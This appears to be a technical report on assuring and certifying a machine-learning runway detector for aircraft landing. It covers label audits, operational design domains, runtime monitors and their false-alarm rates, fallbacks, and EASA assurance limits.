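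LNE runs a voluntary certification for the processes that companies use to develop AI. *AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023) lists annotation quality among the controls for training and test data, along with finding and managing erroneous data. LNE sets objectives and asks for documentation and justification but does not impose technical solutions, so a company has to propose its own checks and defend them to the auditor. LNE also assesses datasets for farming and food companies. agrifoodTEF's *Assessment of dataset quality* lists accuracy among the features assessed, but the method it describes compares the distribution of conditions in the dataset with that in normal use, which would not reveal a misplaced label.

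Renault's weld inspection shows why experts' answers need checking too. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* lists inconsistent results from human error as one limitation of the existing inspection. If engineers used those inspectors' verdicts as labels, they would train the model on the errors and count them as correct when testing it.

Research on other industrial images gives some idea of which label errors matter. *Impact of annotation quality on model performance* tested eight kinds of poor annotation on detectors that look for defects in X-ray images of welds. Wrong locations reduced performance significantly, while wrong categories had little effect. A runway detector has only one category, so nearly all its label errors are wrong locations, missing runways or invented runways.

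Training can sometimes tolerate many wrong labels. *Handling noisy annotations in deep supervised learning* (2023), by Lemghari, Le Hégarat-Mascle and colleagues working on industrial inspection, describes a method for training on noisy labels. With 40% label noise, the method reached over 96% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and over 88% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Both tasks are much easier than finding a distant runway, and real labelling errors are probably concentrated in difficult images rather than spread at random. The result also doesn't justify a noisy test set, because a better training method can't correct the labels used to measure accuracy.

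### A procedure for checking labels

EASA counts labelling controls as part of AI assurance, so an applicant needs a procedure it can show the agency. The procedure should start with a written guide that defines a corner, covers displaced thresholds, and specifies when labellers should reject a picture. The guide should also state the tolerance, preferably both in pixels and as a fraction of the runway's width.

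Two people label the same images without seeing each other's work. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, the difference between their marks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 pixels, each person is therefore typically off by about 1.4 pixels. This comparison only detects errors that differ between people, so it misses errors that both make by following a bad rule in the labelling guide.

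For yes-or-no labels, such as whether the piano is visible, engineers should correct the agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa does this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected from chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two people each answer "visible" for 90% of images, they would agree on 82% by chance alone ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If they agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

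An independent reviewer should also audit a random sample of the labels. If the reviewer checks about 300 labels and finds no errors, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes about 3,000 error-free labels, more than the number of images in the first version's synthetic test set. For a set that small, checking every label makes more sense.

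An audit of projected labels should sample runways instead of images, because one bad coordinate affects every image of a runway. The images in LARD 2.0 depend on about 4,900 sets of coordinates, one for each runway in each source. The reviewer should look at the closest view of each sampled runway, because a 3 m error covers more than 9 pixels from 280 m away but less than half a pixel from 6,000 m, which is too small to see.

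Software can search the remaining labels for possible errors. Engineers can train a detector on part of the data, run it on the rest, and have a person review the labels that differ most from its predictions. They can also run simple geometric checks, such as whether the labelled width matches the runway's known width at that distance. The first method misses errors that the detector has learned to repeat, and the second misses errors that fit the geometry.

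### When label errors outnumber real failures

The better a detector is, the larger the share of its measured errors that comes from wrong labels. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1% of the labels are wrong, and the detector truly fails on 0.1% of images. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | 9,890.1 | 9.9 |
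| **Label wrong** | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The test records about 110 failures, of which roughly 100 are labelling errors. The measured failure rate is therefore 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. Engineers who retrained the detector to reduce the measured rate would mostly be teaching it to reproduce bad labels. Halving the true rate to 0.05% would hardly change the measured rate.

Reviewing the 110 recorded failures by hand takes little work and removes most of the distortion. But it can only raise the detector's score, because nobody checks the images where the label and the detector agree, and if both are wrong in the same way, the error still counts as a success.

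In the table this happens at most 0.1 times in 10,000 images, but that figure depends on the errors being independent. They may not be if people label images by correcting a model's suggestions, and Pixano includes pre-trained models to speed up annotation. If the suggestions come from a model with the same weaknesses as the detector, and labellers accept half of the wrong ones, half of the detector's real failures would count as successes.

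Engineers can reduce this risk by having people label the test set without suggestions. When reviewers settle a disagreement, they shouldn't know which box is the label and which is the detector's answer. They should also review a random sample of the apparent successes. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 apparent successes is actually a failure, they would need to check about 3,000 and find no failures.

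## Handling inputs outside the domain

An ODD limits what an applicant has to prove. The datasets supply evidence for inputs inside the domain, and the applicant claims nothing about other inputs. But if fog is outside the domain, a camera still keeps sending images to the detector after the aircraft flies into it. A safe system therefore has to avoid leaving its domain, detect when it has left, or tolerate the result.

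Making a model tolerate inputs outside its domain takes little effort where it works. Kaakai and colleagues allow a model ODD to extend beyond the operating domain to make the model more robust, and Bougacha and colleagues' detector performed well just outside the landing cone once its training included runways there. This helps only near the limits of listed parameters, because engineers can't add a margin to an unlisted one. It can also hide a departure from the domain, since a detector that keeps working gives no sign that the aircraft has left the cone.

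### Design responses to each category of data

Kaakai and colleagues use their categories of data to plan for problems in service. For each category, they ask how the input could affect the model, what requirement follows, and which design feature would limit the harm. The table below gives the main entries, which they present as examples.

| Category | Possible effect | Requirement | Design response |
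|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Poor performance on some inputs or regions | Correct behaviour, including on new data | Watch for weak regions and drift; switch to another function |
| Edge and corner cases | Malfunction | Correct behaviour at the limits | Monitor extreme values; switch to a backup |
| Outlier | Malfunction | The model must not receive it | Filter it, replace it or route it to another function |
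| Inlier | Wrong response | Keep it out of the training data | Cross-check independent inputs |
| Novelty | Wrong response | Keep it out of the training data | Identify parameters thoroughly; check the outputs |

Outliers are the easiest to plan for because they fall outside a written limit. In the take-off example, a reading from −500 ft is outside the model ODD, so the constituent's pre-processing code can send it to a conventional function instead of the model. If an input is also outside the constituent ODD, the surrounding subsystem must detect and handle it. Each level therefore needs to check inputs before passing them down and have another way to handle those it holds back.

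An inlier passes every limit check because a processing error has moved it into the domain. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing dissimilar or independent inputs to detect such errors. If a scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, a second altitude source will differ by 18,000 ft. The comparison will not reveal the error if both readings go through the same faulty conversion code, so both the sensors and the processing have to be independent.

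Nominal data must also be planned for, because a model can perform badly on ordinary inputs. If testing has revealed particular inputs that the model gets wrong, a monitor can detect them. A camera never produces exactly the same image twice, so a monitor can't rely on matching the images that failed, but an operator could switch the runway detector off at an airport where it performed badly in tests.

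Engineers must keep novelties out of the training data, but this is hard to verify because a novelty by definition satisfies every parameter they specified. They do have more information than the aircraft has in flight. For instance, they can check weather archives and maintenance records, and investigate why one group of images is unusual.

### Are novelties undetectable?

Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect novelties in operation, because any feature it could detect would already be an ODD parameter. The argument holds for the take-off model, which receives only a Mach number and an altitude. A monitor given only those two inputs, such as (0.3, 14,000 ft), cannot detect that the day is hot. A thermometer could, but an engineer who thought of connecting one would presumably also have listed temperature as an ODD parameter.

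For images, the argument is too strong because it assumes that a monitor can detect only features that somebody has named. An image contains far more information than the ODD's parameters capture, and a monitor can detect that an image is unusual overall even if nobody anticipated the cause.

An experiment that Dario and colleagues designed for another purpose can serve as a test. They built a simple detector of unusual images that measures brightness, saturation, entropy (the variety of pixel values) and the amount of edges. It learns the normal range of each property from the training images and rejects any image with a value in the extreme tails. They then degraded 2,212 synthetic runway images in five ways, at three levels of severity, without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. The written ODD excludes fog but does not mention focus or sensor noise, so blurred and noisy images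 are novelties in Kaakai and colleagues' sense.

| Change to the images | Runway detector's error rate | Images the monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| Slight Gaussian noise | 32% | Nearly 100% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% |
| Severe frosted blur | 41% | 72% |

The monitor rejected almost every noisy image and every image with medium or severe defocus, although no ODD parameter described either fault. It rejected only about a third of the slightly defocused images. It rejected images with medium frosted blur no more often than clean images, even though this blur nearly doubled the runway detector's error rate. Presumably, frosted blur at that level barely changes the four properties.

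A monitor can detect a novelty that happens to disturb something it measures. Engineers can't say how often that will happen, because they have no examples of the novelties they haven't thought of. Kaakai and colleagues' argument claims too much when applied to images, but their practical advice to put most of the effort into finding the parameters beforehand still holds.

Their partial remedy is to check the model's outputs and, if one is outside the permitted range, replace it or switch to a backup. This would probably not help in their own example, where the model responds at Mach 0.3 as it should at Mach 0.225. Both speeds are inside the take-off domain, so the output is presumably within the permitted range but comes at the wrong time.

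A runway detector allows tighter checks because its output can be predicted from geometry. In the newer LARD images, a runway 45 m wide should measure about 13 pixels across from 3,000 m away, and the detector's bounding box should grow steadily as the aircraft approaches. A box 60 pixels wide at that distance, or one that jumps across the picture between frames, must be wrong. But a wide motorway mistaken for a runway would pass both checks if it were in roughly the right place.

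### Kinds of runtime monitor

Monitors differ in what they examine, and therefore in what they can miss.

The simplest kind of monitor compares measured conditions with the ODD's limits. Dario and colleagues note that such monitors usually apply fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify. But the monitor needs a sensor for every condition. The landing system is meant to work out the aircraft's position, yet checking that the aircraft is inside the landing cone already requires that position. Dario and colleagues assume that GPS and inertial sensors would supply it. A rough position is good enough far from the runway, but at 280 m, the ±3° limit of LARD 2.0 allows the aircraft less than 15 m to either side. A GPS error of 5 m would be about a third of that.

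A limit check can also use forecasts. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a monitor for cars that covers the road environment, the driving system's behaviour and the state of the vehicle, such as tyre pressure. It has two alert levels with different probability thresholds, so a driver can get a warning before a critical alert. It can also warn when conditions change in a way it had forecast as unlikely, even if they are still within limits.

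Out-of-distribution inputs are those that do not come from the training distribution. Detectors look for them by comparing each input with the training data. Some use simple image statistics. Others use a second neural network that learns to reconstruct familiar images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly.

Other monitors use the model's confidence scores or internal values. A common method rejects answers with confidence scores below a threshold, but neural networks often give wrong answers high scores. Alternatives are to run several models and measure how much their outputs differ, or to record the ranges of internal values that accompanied correct answers in training and reject answers whose values fall outside them.

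Output checks, such as those on the size and movement of the runway box, can be run without access to the model. Engineers have to design them separately for each application, because the checks depend on knowing what a plausible answer looks like.

### How the monitors performed on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors in series. One checks the landing cone, one detects unusual images, and one records ranges of the runway detector's internal values. The runway detector was a small pretrained network that they trained further on 6,410 images of 22 runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed the box too loosely or reported a runway that wasn't there.

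The columns below are calculated from their published proportions for the 2,212 undamaged test images.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 20.5% | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
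| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the images the monitors accepted were only slightly safer than the whole set. On undamaged images, only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than random rejection.

The results on degraded images suggest that the monitors complement each other. Under severe noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The monitor of internal values caught only 6% of those failures, while the detector of unusual images caught practically all of them. Dario and colleagues explain that the same disturbance affects both the model and a monitor tied to it. They cite the monitors' individual gains, which nearly add up when combined, as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This is weaker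 evidence, because the gains from three monitors that rejected images at random would nearly add up too.

They conclude that availability, the share of time the system can be used, is still too low for deployment in safety-critical systems. The figures support this conclusion, since a landing aid that discards 39% of its correct answers would be of little use to a pilot.

A much simpler check, rejecting empty answers, might have worked as well. Each test image contains exactly one runway, so an empty answer is always wrong, and the next processing stage can easily detect it. The published precision (86.9%) and recall (78.1%) imply that the network returned no box in at least 224 images, or 10% of the set. Rejecting these would catch about as many errors as the three monitors combined, without rejecting any correct answers. This estimate is approximate because a recall of 78.1% implies slightly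 more errors than the 20.2% in the table. The errors that matter most are boxes in the wrong place, and a useful evaluation would count them separately.

### Unusual inputs or wrong answers?

Some of the same researchers had earlier questioned whether monitors should look for unusual inputs at all. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to catch the model's errors. They come from LAAS-CNRS, ONERA and other French institutions. For a model $f$ and the true answer $\Omega(x)$, they define the model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

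$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor accepts every input in $D_f$ and rejects all others. Resemblance to the training data is only a rough guide to which inputs belong in $D_f$. A monitor that relies on it can discard correct answers on unfamiliar inputs and can accept wrong answers on familiar ones, which is dangerous.

They also object that nobody can say exactly where "unusual" begins. In one of their examples, a network classified 94% of small photographs correctly. As they raised the brightness in steps, its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Any of these steps could mark the boundary, so the choice is arbitrary. An error, by contrast, is clearly defined as long as the test images have labels.

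To measure how much this matters, the team simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs by using the set each image came from to classify it as usual or unusual. They tested 54 combinations, using three standard image collections, nine sets of unusual images for each, and two networks. The unusual sets contained unknown kinds of object, degraded images or deliberate attacks. Even this perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors when the unusual images showed unknown objects, and it missed more for the other two types. It also rejected many correct answers.

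Those tests probably flatter the detector, because unusual inputs are far rarer in service. Suppose the network errs on 6.3% of ordinary images and on every unusual one. If half the images are unusual, a perfect detector catches 94% of the errors. If one image in 10,000 is unusual, it catches

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.063} \approx 0.16\%$$

Nearly all the remaining errors occur on ordinary images, which the detector is supposed to accept.

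The objection has had some influence. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whatever their source. It notes that even the training data usually contain images that the model gets wrong. In tests by Guérin and colleagues, leaving such images out when fitting a monitor helped a little, raising the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no change in the share of alarms that were right.

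One reply to the objection is to combine detectors of unusual inputs with monitors of the model's behaviour, as Dario and colleagues do. Their group includes three of the four people who raised the objection. The combination is largely consistent with the 2022 paper, which mainly criticised a way of scoring monitors. The 2026 experiment instead scores every monitor by the model errors it catches. By that measure, a detector of unusual images was useful on noisy images but added little on clean ones.

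In safety engineering, leaving the domain matters even when the system's output happens to be correct. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a car that still drives normally outside its ODD but can no longer bring itself to a safe stop. If something then fails, a safe outcome is not guaranteed, and the paper classes this state as "fail-unsafe". A monitor that checks only for driving errors would not detect it.

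A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is meant to catch model errors or inputs outside the ODD. With medium fog, Dario and colleagues' runway detector still gave the right answer on 74% of images, but the monitor for unusual images rejected 79% of all images. Most of these rejections are false alarms if the monitor is meant to catch model errors, but all are correct if it is meant to enforce the ODD, which excludes fog. An applicant has to state which purpose a monitor serves before quoting its false-alarm rate.

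Assurance is difficult for both approaches. Christensen and colleagues leave neural detectors out of their method for deriving an ODD because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren expect it to be hard to show that such detectors are dependable enough, as they explain in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, a companion to their review of safety methods for automated driving. They add that engineers must update the detector whenever the model's training data change. A rule about box sizes avoids the regress of one ODD requiring another, which is a good reason to use simple rules wherever they work.

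### False alarms when departures are rare

A monitor with good test results can still be nearly useless if departures from the domain are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is outside the domain. A monitor catches 95% of these frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019$$

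or about 0.2%. In a million frames, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 that are outside the domain and raises 49,995 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be right, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500.

At 140 knots, an aircraft covers the LARD 2.0 approach in about 80 seconds. At ten frames per second, that gives roughly 800 frames and about 40 false alarms. If each alarm made the crew abandon the landing, almost no flight would land.

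Designers can require several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the probability of five in a row starting at any given frame would be $0.05^5$, or about three in ten million. That amounts to about one false sequence in 4,000 approaches. A lasting departure from the domain, such as fog, would usually trigger the rule within a second or so.

But successive frames show almost the same scene. If an unusual runway surface triggers the monitor once, it will probably trigger it in the next frame as well. In the worst case, 5% of approaches produce false alarms from beginning to end, and waiting for five alarms filters none of them out. Dario and colleagues tested separate images, so their results can't show how often this happens. Engineers need recorded approaches to measure it, and they should count false alarms per landing instead of per frame.

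Monitors that look for model errors have the same problem once the model rarely makes them. In the runway experiment, 38% of the alarms from the monitor of internal values flagged actual errors, largely because the network made so many. If the network erred on one image in 1,000 and the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct.

The system's response should depend on how strong the evidence is that an input is outside the domain. After a weak alarm, the system could ignore one frame and rely on the previous position for a fraction of a second, which does little harm. Abandoning the approach should require stronger or more sustained evidence.

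### Avoiding departures and falling back

An alarm helps only if the system can respond by doing something safer. Research on road vehicles addresses this in more detail than aviation's machine-learning papers do. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* holds that a safety case is incomplete until it shows that the vehicle will not leave its ODD. It presents four generic strategies for ensuring this and links them to use cases, so that one strategy can cover a group of operating conditions.

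*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish project with Volvo and other companies, describes such a use case for a truck. The driver takes the truck onto a motorway and asks the automated system to take over. The system does so only after checking that it can. It then checks continuously that the truck is inside the ODD and will stay there. If it detects that the truck will soon leave the ODD, because of an obstacle, the weather or the planned route, it asks the driver to take back control. If the driver doesn't respond, the system slows the truck to a stop in its lane.

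Much of the protection against inputs outside the domain comes before any alarm, including in landing. An airline can check the forecast before the flight and list the runways whose markings the detector can use. The system can be set not to start outside a fixed range of distances. Runtime monitors then need to handle only what planning can't exclude, such as a sudden steep bank or dirt on the lens.

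Road engineers call a stable, low-risk end state a minimal risk condition. A truck can reach one by stopping, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be another way to navigate, a pilot who takes over, or a go-around. At 280 m from the runway, an aircraft flying at 140 knots is less than four seconds from the threshold. A pilot who has been watching passively may need longer than that to understand the situation.

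The fallback also has to work under the conditions that caused the alarm. A second camera with a different neural network may cope with a software fault, but fog will blind both cameras. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue for a hierarchy of fallback conditions because systems can degrade in many ways.

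A safety argument for the fallback needs evidence for each of its parts. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out these parts for automated trucks that must not drive in heavy snowfall. The system must classify the conditions correctly, determine that they are outside the ODD, and respond with a safe manoeuvre. If it misclassifies heavy snow as light snow, it will not start even a well-designed manoeuvre.

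*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* warns that a vehicle near a limit could cross it many times without detecting it, and leaves the problem to future work. Control engineers often handle similar problems by setting different limits for leaving and returning. For example, the landing system could hand over when the bank angle exceeds 9°, one degree inside a 10° limit to allow for sensor error, and resume only after the angle has stayed below 7° for several seconds.

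Some departures from the domain will still go unnoticed. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren treat this as a residual risk that will always be present, but they expect it to shrink as evidence from testing and operation accumulates.

### Revising the domain in service

Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to analyse outliers found in service because some, such as heavy cargo aircraft that exceed the written take-off speed, belong in the domain. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes the underlying problem as distinguishing a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model represents that envelope badly. Both cases trigger the same alarm. If one flight approaches 4° off the centreline, the crew may have made a mistake, but if every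 flight into a particular airport does so because of a nearby mountain, the 3° limit is probably wrong for that airport.

Alarms can't be the only source of data, because a novelty that no monitor detects raises no alarm. Reviewing random frames can find these novelties, but it is slow. If one frame in 10,000 contains an undetected novelty, a reviewer has to look at about 30,000 frames to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

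For landing, a better method is to check the detector's answers against the flight recording after touchdown. The recording gives the aircraft's position and orientation throughout the approach, so software can calculate where the runway should have appeared in each frame and compare this with the detector's answer. Engineers can then look for clusters of errors that no listed parameter explains. This finds novelties without anyone having to guess the cause first, but it misses those that have not yet caused an error. The comparison is also only as accurate as the recorded position and orientation.

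Christensen and colleagues' method could automate part of the revision, since it derives the ODD from recorded conditions and can update it when new data arrive. Engineers would have to filter the records first. If an aircraft strayed outside the domain and landed safely by luck, adding that flight as a valid example would extend the domain to include conditions the aircraft should have avoided.

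Changing a limit also takes more work than it seems. In their safety argument, Gyllenhammar and colleagues require engineers to re-evaluate the models behind the vehicle's decisions after every change to the ODD. In the companion discussion, they add that the fallback conditions need updating too, and that engineers probably can't automate most of that analysis. For the runway detector, a wider lateral limit would also require new images, new coverage counts and a new test. Aircraft in service would keep the old model in the meantime, so the operator would have to stop using the detector wherever the old limit had proved wrong.

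## Judging whether the evidence supports approval

An assessor at an aviation authority receives all of this work as a single argument that the landing system is safe enough to approve. EASA suggests questions for early talks with an applicant, such as what decision the system may influence, what it should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. The authority should also ask which evidence it can review directly and which needs independent assessment.

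### The argument as a chain of claims

For the runway detector, the argument consists of five claims. Each one relies on those above it.

| Claim | Main evidence | Weakest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD is correct | Expert review, scenarios, flight records | Completeness of the parameter list, which no test can show |
| The data meet their requirements | Coverage counts, distribution checks, label audits | Suitability of synthetic images as a substitute for real ones |
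| The model performs well on the data | Error rates on a separate test set | Number of independent approaches |
| The installed system stays within the ODD | Flight planning, monitors, fallbacks | Detection of conditions that no sensor measures |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Safety assessment | Estimated rate of failures that every safeguard misses |

Checking all the later claims may still not reveal a mistake in an early one, as with the temperature missing from the take-off domain. Doubts also add up, so if the assessor is 95% sure of each of the first four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

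The claim about staying within the ODD can matter more than the detector's test results. Suppose the detector gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 100,000 inside the ODD. One approach in 1,000 leaves the ODD, and the system catches 95% of these departures. If the detector fails on all the departures that the system misses, the total rate is

$$0.999 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx 0.00006$$

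or six in 100,000. Five of those six come from outside the domain, so halving the detector's error rate inside it would reduce the total by only about 8%.

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper has a procedure for the remaining risk. After planning all the other work, the applicant decides whether it has met the objectives for learning assurance and explainability well enough, or whether the system needs another layer of protection, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup or a switch that lets the crew turn the function off. EASA allows this layer to compensate only for gaps in those two areas, such as a model that nobody can fully explain. The applicant must still work out what a failure would do to the aircraft.

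### What Confiance.ai and LNE contribute

Different parts of Confiance.ai's end-to-end methodology can support different claims. Its risk-based method for defining an ODD supports the claim that the domain is correct. DQM and the annotation guide support claims about the data, and the tools the partners tried at Renault evaluate robustness and monitor the model. None of them can settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is for the authority to decide.

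To turn the results into an argument, engineers have to record which claim each result supports. For the aircraft's roll angle, for example, the record would include:

- the permitted range and the system-level condition it came from
- the required distribution
- the exact version of the dataset
- the check, its result and the person who accepted it

If someone later widens the range, the record shows which results no longer apply.

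A well-kept record can still contain a wrong result, so the tools that produce the results also need checking. For example, DQM's entropy score is at its maximum for a dataset in which the shares of good and poor visibility have been swapped. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool should be qualified, at a level that matches the risk, if an organisation relies on it for a safety-related activity without independently verifying its output. A model that labels the weather in thousands of images could well fall under this proposal.

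The methodology's first full trial was meant to convince Renault's own quality managers, so it doesn't show whether an aviation authority would accept an argument built this way.

LNE's process certificate shows that an auditor examined a company's controls on AI development and accepted the company's justification for them. It does not show that a particular detector finds runways or that its operational design domain is right. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's detector made ten times as many errors as the other's.

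In aviation, EASA already approves design organisations and certifies their products separately. Under Issue 2, an approved organisation that wants to introduce AI must apply for a significant change to its design assurance system before it applies for certification of the product. An LNE audit might help a company prepare for the first application, but EASA would still make its own decision.

### Why good data do not prove good behaviour

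A model can learn badly from a perfect dataset. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that arise in training:

- **Approximation error:** even the best function that this type of model can represent differs from the correct one.
- **Estimation error:** the examples are only a sample, so the function that fits them best differs from the best one available.
- **Optimisation error:** the training algorithm stops before it finds the function that fits the examples best.

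Better data mainly reduce the estimation error. If a network is too small to distinguish a distant runway from a motorway, more pictures of both won't help much.

A test on separate data measures the combined effect of all three errors, so the argument needs a performance claim as well as a data claim. But an average result can hide a rare condition in which the model nearly always fails, and a test can't reveal a weakness that none of its images trigger.

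The tested model may also differ from the installed one. Engineers train models on powerful computers and often have to convert them to run on aircraft computers, which have less memory and speed. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the two environments can produce subtly different results. For instance, if a detector reports a runway only when its confidence is at least 0.5, a rounding difference that changes 0.501 to 0.499 will make it miss the runway. The three engineers explain that checks on individual pieces of software or hardware can't show whether the installed model matches the trained one. The installed model therefore has to be tested again after integration.

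### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a detector fails on a fraction $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a limit of one failure in 100,000 trials, engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. They need about 474,000 if one failure occurs and about 630,000 if two occur. If they retrain the model to correct a failure, they have to start counting again because the retrained model is a new model.

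Camera frames from the same approach are not independent trials. They show the same runway, through the same lens and in nearly the same light, so if the detector gets one frame right, it will probably get the next one right too. At ten frames per second, a 50-second approach gives 500 frames, so 300,000 frames come from only 600 approaches.

Statisticians have a standard approximation for samples that come in groups like this. With $m$ frames per approach and a correlation $\rho$ between the results of frames from the same approach, $n$ frames are worth about

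$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 300,000 frames without a failure, the approximate bounds are as follows.

| Correlation within an approach | Equivalent independent frames | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.1 | 5,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 600 | 1 in 200 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the bound six times weaker. Engineers can't tell from a failure-free test which row applies, because they need failures to measure how strongly failures cluster. The cautious choice is to count approaches and claim a bound of only 1 in 200.

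Even if frames were perfectly independent, the result for whole approaches would be no better. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 frames, about 1 in 200 approaches would still contain at least one bad frame. A landing system can probably ignore a single bad frame, but a long run of wrong answers is dangerous, and engineers can measure how often such runs happen only by testing complete approaches.

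The approaches may not be independent either. If the 600 approaches covered only 30 runways, a weakness related to a runway's appearance would affect every approach to that runway. If the engineers chose the 30 runways at random and the detector succeeded on all of them, they could be 95% confident only that it has such a weakness on fewer than about 10% of runways.

One test aircraft flying 20 approaches a day would take 41 years to collect 300,000 real approaches. A simulator could produce them far sooner, but the bound would then apply only to simulated approaches, and nobody has measured how well this detector's performance on those predicts its performance on real ones.

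A fleet in service is more promising, because a hundred aircraft each landing five times a day would complete 300,000 approaches in 600 days. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's Proposed Issue 3, the agency would let systems gather experience in "shadow operations". For landing, this could mean running the detector on ordinary flights without letting it influence them. Engineers would have to leave the model unchanged throughout, and the result would apply mainly to the runways and weather the fleet had encountered.

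### Limits on criticality and learning type

The required number of trials rises steeply with the seriousness of a failure. Guidance for large aeroplanes gives a rough maximum rate for each grade of failure, and each grade usually corresponds to a development assurance level (DAL).

| Effect of the failure | Usual DAL | Rough limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
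| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

The last column is a calculation, not a requirement. Authorities don't ask anyone to test conventional software for this long.

Air traffic systems on the ground use two other scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), on which 1 is the strictest. EASA's Issue 2 and Draft 7 of ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, set these limits:

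| Text and type of learning | Aircraft | Ground, SWAL | Ground, AL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 2, supervised | No stricter than DAL C | No stricter than SWAL 3 | No stricter than AL 4 |
| Issue 2, unsupervised | DAL D | SWAL 4 | AL 5 |
| Draft 7, supervised only | No stricter than DAL C | No stricter than SWAL 2 | No stricter than AL 3 |

The two texts have the same limit for supervised learning on aircraft, but the draft standard covers one more assurance level for ground systems. The developer of an air traffic system at SWAL 2 could therefore follow the standard and still be outside what EASA was prepared to accept under Issue 2.

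EASA says it set its limits because there is little operational experience with its guidance and because applicants do not yet have accepted ways to meet some objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, one of the immature areas is objective LM-04, which requires a quantified bound on how well the model generalises. EASA also does not let applicants lower the level for one part of an ML constituent. On the draft standard, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the joint committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any initial guidance for DAL A or B.

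The newer EASA texts cover more types of learning and automation, but there is no sign that they extend to DAL A or B. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 3 does not mention assurance levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes one possible relaxation, in which an EASA board could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall. The level could not fall below a fixed floor, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. A system that would otherwise need DAL B might then be eligible at DAL C, depending on where EASA sets those limits.

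In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that its proposed binding rules, NPA 2025-07, will initially limit how critical an AI system may be, but it does not name a level in the article. The rules will also prohibit safety-related systems from learning during operation, so developers will have to train models offline and release each update through a controlled process. The ban makes the statistics easier to apply, because a bound measured on one version of a model is weak evidence about a version that has since changed by learning.

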